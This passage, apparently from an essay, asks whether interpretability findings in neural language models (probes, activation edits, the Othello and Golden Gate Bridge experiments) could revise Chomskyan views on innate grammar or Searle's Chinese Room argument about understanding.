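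Chomsky's followers would want to know whether the structure in a network is the same as the structure in human speakers. Hewitt and Manning's trees don't settle that, partly because they are a standard kind used to annotate text, not the structures that Chomsky's merge operation builds. Futrell and Mahowald note that language models' activations can predict activity in the language areas of the brain. That has the same weakness as evidence from probes, since two systems can carry the same information and use it differently. Futrell and Mahowald also cite research in which the strategies found inside networks led to correct new predictions about how people perform. This is better evidence, because the networks' strategies could have been nothing like people's.

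A Chomskyan should change their mind about innate grammar if one network passed several of these tests together. A network with no built-in grammar would have to learn from about as many words as a child hears and then form questions by the adult rule. Edits to its activations would have to show that it uses phrases to form them, and it would have to struggle with the languages that people can't learn in the ordinary way. No network has met all these conditions. Some of Chomsky's allies say that networks are irrelevant because they can imitate anything. If they also treat every failure as confirmation of their view, no experiment on a network could change their minds.

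No finding about a model's internal structure could change Searle's mind about programs. The man in the Chinese Room could carry out the Othello experiment himself, adding the extra vector to his sums as instructed and handing back a different symbol, without learning that a disc had changed sides or that there was a game. Searle could also say that the researchers chose the name "Golden Gate Bridge" after looking at the texts that made the feature active. His critics can answer that the feature responds to the bridge whatever it is called. But Searle had already granted that a program can contain any causal pattern its designers like, and denied that such a pattern is enough for understanding.

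Searle allowed that a computer's hardware might produce consciousness, so a discovery about the physical causes of consciousness could persuade him that a particular machine understands. He would still credit the hardware, not the program. He would give up his view of programs only if a well-supported theory of the brain implied that anything that goes through the right pattern of steps is conscious. Probes and edits can show whether a machine has a given pattern, but only research on people and other conscious animals could show that the pattern is enough for consciousness.
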